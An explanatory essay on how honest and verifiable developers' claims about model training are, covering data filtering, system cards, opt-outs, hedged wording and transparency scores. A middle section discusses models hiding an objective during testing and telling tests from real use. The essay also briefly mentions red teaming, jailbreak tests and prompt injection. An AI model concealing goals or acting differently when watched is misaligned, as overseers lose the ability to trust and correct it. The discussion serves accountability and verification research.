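# What AI Developers Can Truthfully Tell Users About How a Model Was Trained

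## How a model is trained and where its developer describes it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish statements about how they built them, such as which data they left out, which behaviour they trained for, and how hard they tried to make the model fail before selling access to it. These are process claims, because they concern what the developer did. Outcome claims concern what the finished model does or cannot do, and users can test a few of these in a chat window. Process claims are harder to check because they describe past events inside a company, on machines that outsiders never see. How far a user can rely on one depends on what records the developer kept and how much of them it has published, and both vary between stages of development.

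### From collected text to a product

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, and release. The steps overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. A developer that buys a dataset from a vendor, for example, can honestly vouch for it only as far as the vendor's records go.

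Developers first collect text with crawlers, which are programs that download web pages. They add licensed archives, text from paid writers and text generated by other models. Filters then remove duplicates and some of the harmful or private material. No one reads a collection of trillions of words, so even the developer knows its data mostly through the filters, counts and samples. It can still keep good records, including crawl logs, contracts, the code of each filter and a list of the files in the final set.

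Outsiders see far less of a model's training than its developer does. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, assesses item by item what Anthropic had published about its Claude 4 models. Anthropic named the kinds of sources it used and its crawler, ClaudeBot, and explained how a website can block it. It did not disclose its largest public datasets, its licensed sources, the size of the collection, the mix of languages or the purpose of each filter, calling this information proprietary. The researchers gave Anthropic the point on three of the first eighteen items, all of which concern data.

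In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes this collection as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. Each document changes a great many weights slightly, and the trained weights contain no list of the training documents. The developer's files are therefore the most reliable source for what the data contained.

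The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as Bengio and colleagues report, so outsiders cannot repeat it just to check a claim. The developer can keep the settings, the logs and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and it has good reason to guard them closely. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of that model, which it released in September 2026. The public usually learns that pretraining took place and roughly when the data ends.

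Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on example conversations, using the same prediction method as in pretraining, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Post-training also includes refusal training, which aims to make the model decline certain requests, and the training of "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

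The developer has the example conversations, the instructions it gave to paid annotators, the grading rules and the scores over time from post-training, but it makes very little of this public. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no credit for describing its annotator instructions in earlier research papers, because it was unclear whether the company still used those instructions.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave in order to find its failures. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and they can use the failures they find in the next round of training. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-6 Astra to resist malicious instructions. It therefore took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get around refusal training) from a separate attacker that had supplied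 no training data. A developer can log the model version, attack method and result of every attempt, while users get success rates and a description of the method.

Developers release a model as part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Many such systems also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. Readers therefore need to know whether a claim concerns the model or the product. Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, whereas organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A true statement about how Anthropic trained the weights applies to both products,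 but a statement about which requests a product will block may apply to only one.

Models and their published descriptions can change after release. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three days that month. One revision replaced health test scores that had come from a misconfigured evaluation. On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of two models it had already released, and on 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also warns that the scores it lists for its older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A score listed under a model's name may therefore describe a version the user has never used.

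### The documents in which users meet process claims

Most process claims reach the public in a type of document that is less than ten years old. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), traces the type to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. Their model card was a structured summary of a model's intended uses, its performance across groups of people and settings, its training and test data, and its ethical caveats. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a companion document for datasets, the datasheet, which explains why and how a dataset was assembled, what it contains and what it is good for.

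Meta introduced system cards in 2022, arguing that models seldom work alone. Its example was an image classifier, which predicts what a picture shows. The same classifier can be part of a tool that flags harmful posts and another that recommends posts, so a card for the classifier alone describes neither tool well.

The documents have kept the name but grown much longer. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. *Model Cards*, from the website Free Systems, compares 28 models based on such documents and puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Most of the OpenAI card's table of contents lists tests on the finished model, so a reader finds many outcome claims there but has to search for the process claims.

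Developers also make claims about training inside their products. A setting that keeps a user's conversations out of training is a promise about the training process, and its help page gives the terms. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic listed data from users who had "opted in" among its sources, while researchers at Stanford CRFM recorded opt-out notices in Anthropic's apps. These can both be accurate, because a system card describes the data behind one model, while a setting governs what the company may do with conversations for as long as the setting applies. A user who has read only one of the two could easily misunderstand the other.

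Developers also publish specifications of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Claude's Constitution. Users can usefully learn from these what the company wants, but not how the model was trained or how it turned out. A company can publish a rule, train on it badly and end up with a model that doesn't follow it. In the Astra card, OpenAI separates the intention from the result. It cites the Model Spec for the principles on users under 18, then reports how the model scored on tests of them. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model criticised the Constitution's rule that it follow hard constraints even where it considers them unethical. Criticising a rule is different from breaking it, but the example still shows that the text and the trained model are separate things.

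### How much developers disclose

Some developers of open models, whose weights outsiders can obtain, have documented their training data in detail. Meta's 2023 card for its first LLaMA model broke the data down by source, and NTIA reproduces the figures: 67% from CCNet and 15% from C4, both cleaned collections of web pages, 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books, and the rest from scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. BigScience, the research project behind the BLOOMZ model, published a separate card listing the dataset's specific sources, as well as a paper on the fine-tuning. Readers who know the sources can check specific details, such as whether C4 includes a certain website.

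The equivalent passage for GPT-6 Astra is one 23-word sentence, in which OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The section on data and training starts on page 6 of the card and ends by page 7. In a summary elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but it does not explain there what changed.

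OpenAI wrote more about training data in earlier system cards than in the one for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the data in four sentences, which cover three broad kinds of source and mention classifiers that screen for harmful content. The preview card for GPT-5.6 repeats the passage almost word for word. The shorter text for Astra is not evidence that OpenAI filters less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, goes into far more detail than the card.

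Anthropic similarly describes the training data in its Fable 5 card as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, cleaned using methods including deduplication and classification. The section on training data begins on page 12, and the next section, on crowd workers, begins on the same page.

The broadest measurement of these habits is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was just under 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they shared no information about their data. Across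 the field, training data was among the topics companies were least open about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. This also weakens outcome claims, since a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

Some of the fall since 2024 may be due to the team rewriting many of the indicators for 2025 and adding companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. New indicators could plausibly explain the losses for Amazon, Anthropic and Google, which were six points or fewer each. They less easily explain Meta's loss of 29 points or Mistral's of 37. Some disclosures also stopped. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

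Whether a developer releases its models openly is a weak guide to how much it discloses. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models scored better on the whole, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Meta was already disclosing less by its second LLaMA model, whose card described the training data only as a "new mix" of publicly available data. A high score also shows only that a company disclosed information, not that the information matches the training run. The scorers worked from published documents and from company reports, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports.

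Three claims are common in these documents. The evidence for "We left this material out of the training data" is crawl logs, file lists and filter code. The evidence for "We trained the model to refuse harmful requests" is the examples and grading rules used in post-training, though many users will take the claim to mean that the model does refuse. The evidence for "We red-teamed the model extensively before release" is the logs of the attacks, but whether the claim is true also depends on what the developer counts as extensive.

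## What makes an assurance about training honest

An assurance is a statement a developer makes to users for them to rely on. "We removed our customers' emails from the training data" is an assurance when a company publishes it for customers who are deciding what to upload. The same sentence in an engineer's notes is only a description, because nobody has asked customers to rely on it.

Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the "Assurance View", on which a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her, and her assurance partly justifies your belief. Jennifer Lackey objects that if your friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, an eavesdropper who knows your friend as well as you do seems to have just as much reason to believe it. The objection looks right for published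 claims about training, since a journalist who reads a page meant for customers learns as much from it as they do. But the invitation does change the developer's responsibility, because the customers acted on the developer's word. That is a good reason to hold assurances to a stricter standard than descriptions, even though assurances are no better as evidence.

A statement of intent, such as "we will not train on your files", can be sincere when the company makes it and still be broken later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The scores are based on what the companies disclosed, so a company with a low score may have kept a promise without disclosing that it did.

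A guarantee is stronger than an assurance, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* records that some philosophers use the two words for the same act. John Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by the credibility each requires, according to the same encyclopedia's *Which Kind of Norm?*. A developer that says its model will never reveal a password is making a guarantee about every future conversation, which no finite set of tests can support. If the developer tried 5,000 times to extract the password from the released version and saw no leak, it could truthfully say that.

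### Process claims and outcome claims

"We removed instructions for making explosives from the pretraining data" is a process claim, and "the model cannot explain how to make explosives" is an outcome claim. Either can be true without the other, so evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other. A model may work out the answer from ordinary chemistry texts, and a small model may be unable to give it even though the instructions were in its data.

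Outcome claims can also be either descriptive or normative, a distinction Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. "The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in this test set" is descriptive. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative, because it also depends on how much risk is acceptable. A developer with excellent grounds for the first claim can still have poor grounds for the second.

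*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is the field's standard account of when people can check such statements. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, without requiring certainty or mathematical proof. Its examples range from "we will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor could check against records, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which would be almost impossible to refute. Brundage, Avin and colleagues warn that many claims about AI development are too vague to assess with publicly available information, so people are likely to either trust or reject the technology blindly.

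An assurance about training can be divided into claims, evidence and arguments, as safety cases are in the nuclear and aviation industries. Take the claim that a certain novel was not in the training data. The evidence might be a search of the final files for the title and for a hundred sentences from the book. The argument is that such a search would have found any copy. A developer can report the search accurately and still be wrong about the novel, because the search could miss a translation. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends checking test results in a similar way, by asking exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

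### Five tests of honesty

An honest assurance passes five tests:

1. The claim is true.
2. The developer has adequate grounds for it.
3. It does not invite a false inference.
4. It states its scope.
5. The developer corrects it when it stops being true.

A developer can misinform users as badly through a sincere mistake as through a lie. On the most widely accepted definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses, a liar says something he does not believe so that someone else will believe it. Suppose that a developer searches its data for a set of exam questions, deletes every copy it finds and announces that the model never saw them. If the search missed a copy that a website had reposted in Portuguese, the announcement is false, but the developer has not lied. The same is true if a developer says that it never graded a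 model's written reasoning and then finds that its code did so by accident.

It seems fair to hold assurances about training to a stricter standard than conversation and require them to be true. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues that the rules people actually enforce for assertions require neither knowledge nor truth. That may be right for conversation, where listeners can ask questions and the speaker can back down. But most readers of a system card cannot question its writer, and some will build products based on what they read. The writer's sincerity still matters when assigning blame for a false assurance.

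Being right by luck is not enough either. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Timothy Williamson and others explain this with a rule that people should assert only what they know. Rival accounts require less, such as a reasonable belief or, in Paul Grice's version, adequate evidence. The accounts differ over cases like lotteries, where many people find it wrong to say flatly before the draw that a ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will.

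Training data can put a developer in the same position. Suppose the developer's filter removes 99.9% of the documents it wants to exclude, and an author asks whether her memoir, which is one of them, is still in the data. The filter very probably removed it, but if there were 100,000 such documents, about 100 remain, and hers may be among them. The developer should not answer with an unqualified no. It can give her the odds, or search the final files for the memoir and tell her what it found.

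A true statement can also mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. It is not a lie on the traditional definition, though some philosophers count it as one. A developer would mislead in a similar way if it announced that it had removed all medical records from the pretraining data but did not mention those it used in post-training. Readers who do not know that training has stages would conclude that the model never learned from medical records. They would make the same mistake if the omission were careless, so the test for a misleading assurance has to be what a reasonable reader would infer, whatever the developer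 intended. Consumer law has a similar test.

On scope, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers state which version of a system they tested, in what environment, with which components running, and what uncertainty remains. A developer making a claim about training data would similarly state which model and stage of training the claim covers, how it defined the excluded material, and the filter's error rate.

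OpenAI sometimes states the scope of its test results well. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it explains that it did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power per answer, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. It explains that the estimate comes from replaying recent conversations with an older model and leaves out the product's other safeguards. Products that switch between models are harder to cover. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT passed users to a smaller "mini" model once they reached a usage limit. An assurance about the larger model was of little use to those users unless it also covered the mini model.

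The last test applies to process claims even though the past does not change, because a developer may discover that a claim was false from the start. It may also have written the claim in the present tense, as in "we do not train on customer files", and then changed its practice. Users who relied on the old text need to learn what is different. OpenAI updated the chain-of-thought section of the GPT-5.4 card on 24 April 2026, seven weeks after publication, and marked the section with the date. The notice does not list the changes, so readers have to find the March version and compare the two.

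### What hedged wording commits a developer to

Developers often hedge claims to match their evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker who moves from "it is so" to "it is probably so" under questioning has retreated to a weaker claim. The retreat is honest if the evidence is weak, but a hedge can also weaken a claim so much that almost nothing would make it false.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that it used its Moderation API, a tool that flags harmful text, and safety classifiers "to help prevent the use of harmful or sensitive content". This claims that OpenAI ran these tools on the data for that purpose and that they helped, but not that they kept out all or even most such content. The same hedge applies to sexual content involving a minor, the gravest category in the sentence.

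Seven months later, in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI wrote that it used safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce" the use of such content, and it no longer named the Moderation API. The new sentence is logically weaker, because "prevent or reduce" is true whenever "prevent" is true and in other cases too. It is also less likely to mislead. A hurried reader could take "help prevent" to mean that no harmful content got through, whereas "reduce" suggests that some did. The change is not evidence that the filtering became worse. OpenAI gave no figure in either passage for how much the classifiers caught or missed, and both sentences would be true even if the classifiers had removed only a handful of documents.

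A developer that samples its data can make a more useful claim. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen documents from the filtered collection and find none that should have been removed. If the reviewers can recognise such documents, the developer can be 95% confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that they make up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the collection. A collection of a billion documents could still contain as many as about 300,000 of them. "We found none in a random sample of 10,000" is a modest claim, but evidence could refute it, and users can work out how many such documents might remain.

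QuillBot, a company that sells a writing assistant, says, "We do not intentionally train models on sensitive personal information." The word "intentionally" limits the claim to what the company set out to do. An internal plan to collect medical histories would refute it, but finding medical histories in the data would not. QuillBot then explains that its public text, user data and synthetic data may contain personal or sensitive information because the datasets are so large, and that it automatically replaces certain sensitive fields before training. So it expects some of this material to be there and trains on the data anyway. Read alone, the opening sentence would suggest that the data contains no sensitive information, but the explanation beneath it corrects that impression. QuillBot makes a firmer claim about data that its own annotators label, saying that it removes any personal information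 encountered during the work. Because this claim is about conduct, an auditor could check it against the annotation records.

### Why users should care about process at all

The argument for caring about process has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People use models in situations that neither they nor the developer have tested.
2. Test results support a prediction about those situations only if there is some reason to expect the model to behave there as it did in the tests.
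3. Facts about training sometimes supply such a reason, or take one away.
4. The developer has these facts, and users cannot get them just by using the model.
5. A true statement of these facts can therefore improve users' predictions about the model.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the GPT-5.4 card provides a good example of it. OpenAI reports scores for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. It adds that both tests are portions of the data it used for training, so they do not show how well the model handles new attacks. A reader who didn't know this about the training process would probably read too much into the scores.

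Some people also care about how a model was trained, regardless of the result. A novelist who objects to a company training on her books has a complaint even if the model behaves well and never reproduces a line of them.

One can object that only outcomes matter. Careful data filtering does not help a patient who still gets dangerous advice from the model. If process matters only because it predicts behaviour, it seems better to measure the behaviour directly, which outsiders can do without trusting anyone. Disclosures about process may also do little good in practice. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds three gaps in current data disclosure policies: their requirements often do not serve their stated goals, enforcement lags behind the rules, and the disclosed information does not meaningfully change what developers do or what the public understands.

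This case is strong for many ordinary properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a certain capability, or to put bounds on its bias. They deny that such tests can show the absence of a hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In terms of probability:

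odds of a hidden objective after the tests = odds before × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If both kinds of model would pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and a clean record does not change the odds. Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance "fragile" when its evidence does not raise the odds that the claim is true, or when no independent party can reproduce the check, though the claim may still be true.

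Perfect hiding is an extreme case, however. A model that fails to hide in one of every 1,000 tests on average has a 63% chance of being caught at least once in 1,000 independent tests, and a 99% chance in 5,000, so a long clean record would be strong evidence against hiding at that rate. But nobody knows the rate for a real model. It may also be lower in tests than in use, since models can now distinguish between them, according to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

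Seth and Sankarapu's preferred remedy is to look inside the model, for example by using simple classifiers to read its internal activity or by comparing it before and after a stage of training. The comparison needs a checkpoint that only the developer has, so it is partly evidence about process. They also cite an experiment in which teams searched for hidden objectives. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data, but the result does not separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. On the whole, their argument supports giving auditors access more than it supports publishing statements to users, because a sentence in a system card, like a clean test record, cannot rule out a hidden objective.

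Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what they know. Someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can write text that evades it, and a competitor could copy a data mixture that was expensive to develop. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says that it leaves out some of its defences against prompt injection because attackers would adapt, so readers at least know that the list is incomplete.

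Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that developers who keep evidence secret should either let qualified outsiders review it confidentially or make a narrower claim. Under their proposal, which is for papers at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a claim that nobody outside the company could review might appear as background but could not support the conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold. Honesty does not require this much, because a developer with solid private evidence can truthfully make a strong claim even if nobody else can check it. But outside review matters a great deal to users, who otherwise have only the company's word. Some philosophers hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and others that a listener may believe what she hears unless she has grounds for doubt. On both views, a company's commercial interest in how it describes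 its own product is a reason for caution.

### How well developers support their published claims

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* (2026) graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. The paper rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

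These grades measure the support that readers can see, so an unsubstantiated claim may still be true. The interval around the main figure, 33.5% to 42.8%, comes from repeatedly resampling the 412 claims. It accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for an overly strict grader or unrepresentative documents. Cards on Hugging Face mostly accompany models that anyone can download, and may differ a good deal from the long system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined the narrower question of whether a reader could validate claims using only the information released alongside them, and found that this was possible for 21% of 61 claims from 12 developers. The main obstacles included ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the method, and lack of access to the test setting. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the grades reported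 here.

The best evidence on correction concerns a different kind of document, the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve from 12 developers, traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions, and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. Developers gave an account of eight revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 30% of these changes at all. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the substance or direction of the change. The headline figure of 64% counts both groups as silent.

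Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter count, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of research, "e.g. 2x", over 2020–2024 rates. It changed this to an acceleration over "historical rates", but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement.

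The direction of Zhu's finding is more certain than the exact percentages. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models also coded whether changes were announced. Their agreement with his codes fell below the usual standard, although their totals differed from his by only a few points. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment lowers the 64% to 49%. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and suggests that the people who write change logs may simply be keen on what they have added. He left out system cards, so his figures do not show how often developers alter claims about a finished training run without announcing it.

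Redlines, which are marked-up copies that show every edit, solve much of the problem. Zhu counted seven revisions of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic published redlines for five of them, though not for the largest. In the one revision he traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the change log and version history that Anthropic published with it left out two. Readers of a redline still have to work out for themselves which edits matter.

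## Claims that data was left out of training

A developer that says it left data out of training may mean that it excluded a source, that it removed whatever a filter flagged, or that the data contains nothing of a certain kind. "We do not train on our business customers' chats" excludes a source. The developer decides this before building the dataset and, with good records, can check the claim against its list of files. "We removed the documents that our classifier flagged as bomb-making instructions" describes what a filter caught, and is true no matter how badly the filter performed. "There are no bomb-making instructions in the training data" also covers documents that no filter recognised, so a developer that trains on trillions of words of web text can almost never justify the claim.

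Readers can easily mistake a claim that a developer didn't crawl a website for a claim that the website's content was left out of training. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and Anthropic says in its notice on model training that its crawler respects these requests. In the same notice, it lists material that third parties have gathered and made openly available as another source. Even if Anthropic's statement about its own crawler is true, a newspaper that blocks that crawler may still have articles in Claude's training data, because another crawler copied them or a reader pasted them into a forum.

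### Users' conversations

A promise not to train on someone's conversations is the easiest common exclusion for a developer to keep, because the developer holds the conversations and knows which account each came from and what setting applied. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as products that collect conversations to improve their answers. According to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), all of these except Meta AI do so by default. Meta's rules vary by country and give people in the EU ways to object.

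Users are likely to misunderstand the exceptions to an opt-out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states the company's promise that once a user opts out, it will not train on new conversations. The promise does not cover earlier ones. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on the full environment in which it works, and changing the setting in ChatGPT does not affect it. Temporary Chats are not used for training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, through which programmers use the models, unless the customer opts in.

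Anthropic used to promise consumers more than it does now about leaving their chats out of training. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) described a policy of training on prompts and answers only with permission, for example when a user rated a reply. In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it was giving Free, Pro and Max users "the choice" to contribute their chats. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the new terms allow training unless the user turns it off. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is more useful to someone who never opens the settings, because it tells them what happens by default.

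Anthropic's 2025 policy covers "new or resumed" chats, so a user who reopens an old conversation can make it eligible for training. Anthropic keeps the chats of people who allow training for five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. It won't use a deleted chat in future training, but deleting it doesn't change a model already trained on it. Anthropic also separates chats from the user's ID before using them, which protects her privacy but presumably makes her chats harder to find later if she wants them removed.

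The exception for safety review is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company may use a consumer's chats to improve its models if the user has allowed it, sent feedback, or opted in some other way (such as by joining a tester programme), or if a conversation has been flagged for safety review. For flagged conversations, the page mentions training models for Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. In 2024, according to Axios, Anthropic said it could use flagged material to improve its abuse detection but not the models themselves. Anthropic's current training notice lists flagged conversations among the sources of data for training "our models", with no such limit. Users cannot tell from these pages whether a flagged chat could help train a future version of Claude or only a tool that detects abuse.

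A user who opts out cannot know which of her chats Anthropic will flag. The company could truthfully tell her, "If you opt out, we will not train on your new chats unless you send us feedback or we flag them for safety review," but not "We never train on your chats."

### Personal data, abuse imagery and copyrighted works

No developer that crawls the web can exclude personal data by source, because people write about each other everywhere. Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format. A forum post about the divorce of an unnamed baker in a small town is much harder for it to detect, even though any neighbour would recognise the baker. Developers word their claims accordingly. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.4 card that it filters data "to reduce" personal information, and Anthropic says that it does not set out to use personal data but that its training data may "incidentally"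 include some. Without figures for what the filters missed, developers can't honestly claim much more than this.

Anthropic adds that it trains Claude not to disclose personal data from its training set. This claim covers only Claude's answers, and the data is still in the training set. If Claude doesn't disclose a person's details, she still can't conclude that they were left out of training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and that even people who deliberately try to extract training data recover only some of it.

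Developers can check for images of child sexual abuse by comparing each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a database of known images. Stanford CRFM gives matching against the database of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as an example of a method a company could disclose. A match is very strong evidence, but a new image has no entry in the database and an altered copy may not match. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it removed every file that matched a known image, but not that no abuse images remain. It could make a stronger claim if it discarded all sexual images. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse among those linked from LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

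Claims about copyright are different because a crawl of the web consists largely of copyrighted works. In most countries, an author has copyright as soon as she writes something down. "We trained on no copyrighted works" is therefore almost certainly false for any general-purpose chatbot. But a developer can know where it got each file and what licence came with it, and if it used only licensed and public-domain material, it can truthfully say so.

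Adobe made this kind of claim for Firefly, an image generator it launched in 2023. It advertised Firefly as safe for commercial use, saying that it had trained the model on Adobe Stock, its own library of licensed images, and on openly licensed and public-domain works. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of Firefly's training data consisted of AI-generated images, including Adobe Stock images made with Midjourney and other generators. Artists had accused Midjourney of training on their work without permission. Adobe replied that it moderates every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including the small share made with AI, to keep out trademarks, logos, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

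The reply answers a narrower question than customers probably had. Moderators can't tell from an AI-generated picture whose work the generator was trained on. Adobe's claim about where the images came from was true, since contributors had submitted them under its terms. But many customers chose Firefly to avoid models trained on scraped art, and they would reasonably have inferred that no such model had made any of Firefly's training images. Adobe could have prevented that inference by adding that about 5% of the images were AI-generated.

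### What filters miss

Text that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon is scattered across papers, textbooks and forums, so a developer that wants to exclude it has to rely on a filter. Even a very good filter misses a lot. Suppose a collection has one billion documents, of which one million (0.1%) are unwanted. A filter that catches 99% of the unwanted documents leaves 10,000 behind. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, the developer loses about ten million of them, or ten for every unwanted document removed.

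In general, for N documents of which a share p is unwanted, a filter that catches a share r of the unwanted documents and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones has these results:

unwanted documents left = N × p × (1 − r)

harmless documents lost = N × (1 − p) × f

Most filters give each document a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it discards the document. A lower threshold catches more of both kinds. The rates in this table are invented, but they show the trade-off for the same billion documents:

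| Threshold | Share of unwanted caught | Share of harmless flagged | Unwanted left | Harmless lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Medium | 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Strict | 99.9% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 million |

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on dangerous biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues deliberately chose a strict filter. It discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

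Developers also have trouble measuring how much a filter has missed. After the medium filter in the table, only about one remaining document in 99,000 is unwanted, so a random sample of 10,000 would usually contain none. Developers can instead test the filter on documents that people or models have labelled, but those may not resemble the real collection.

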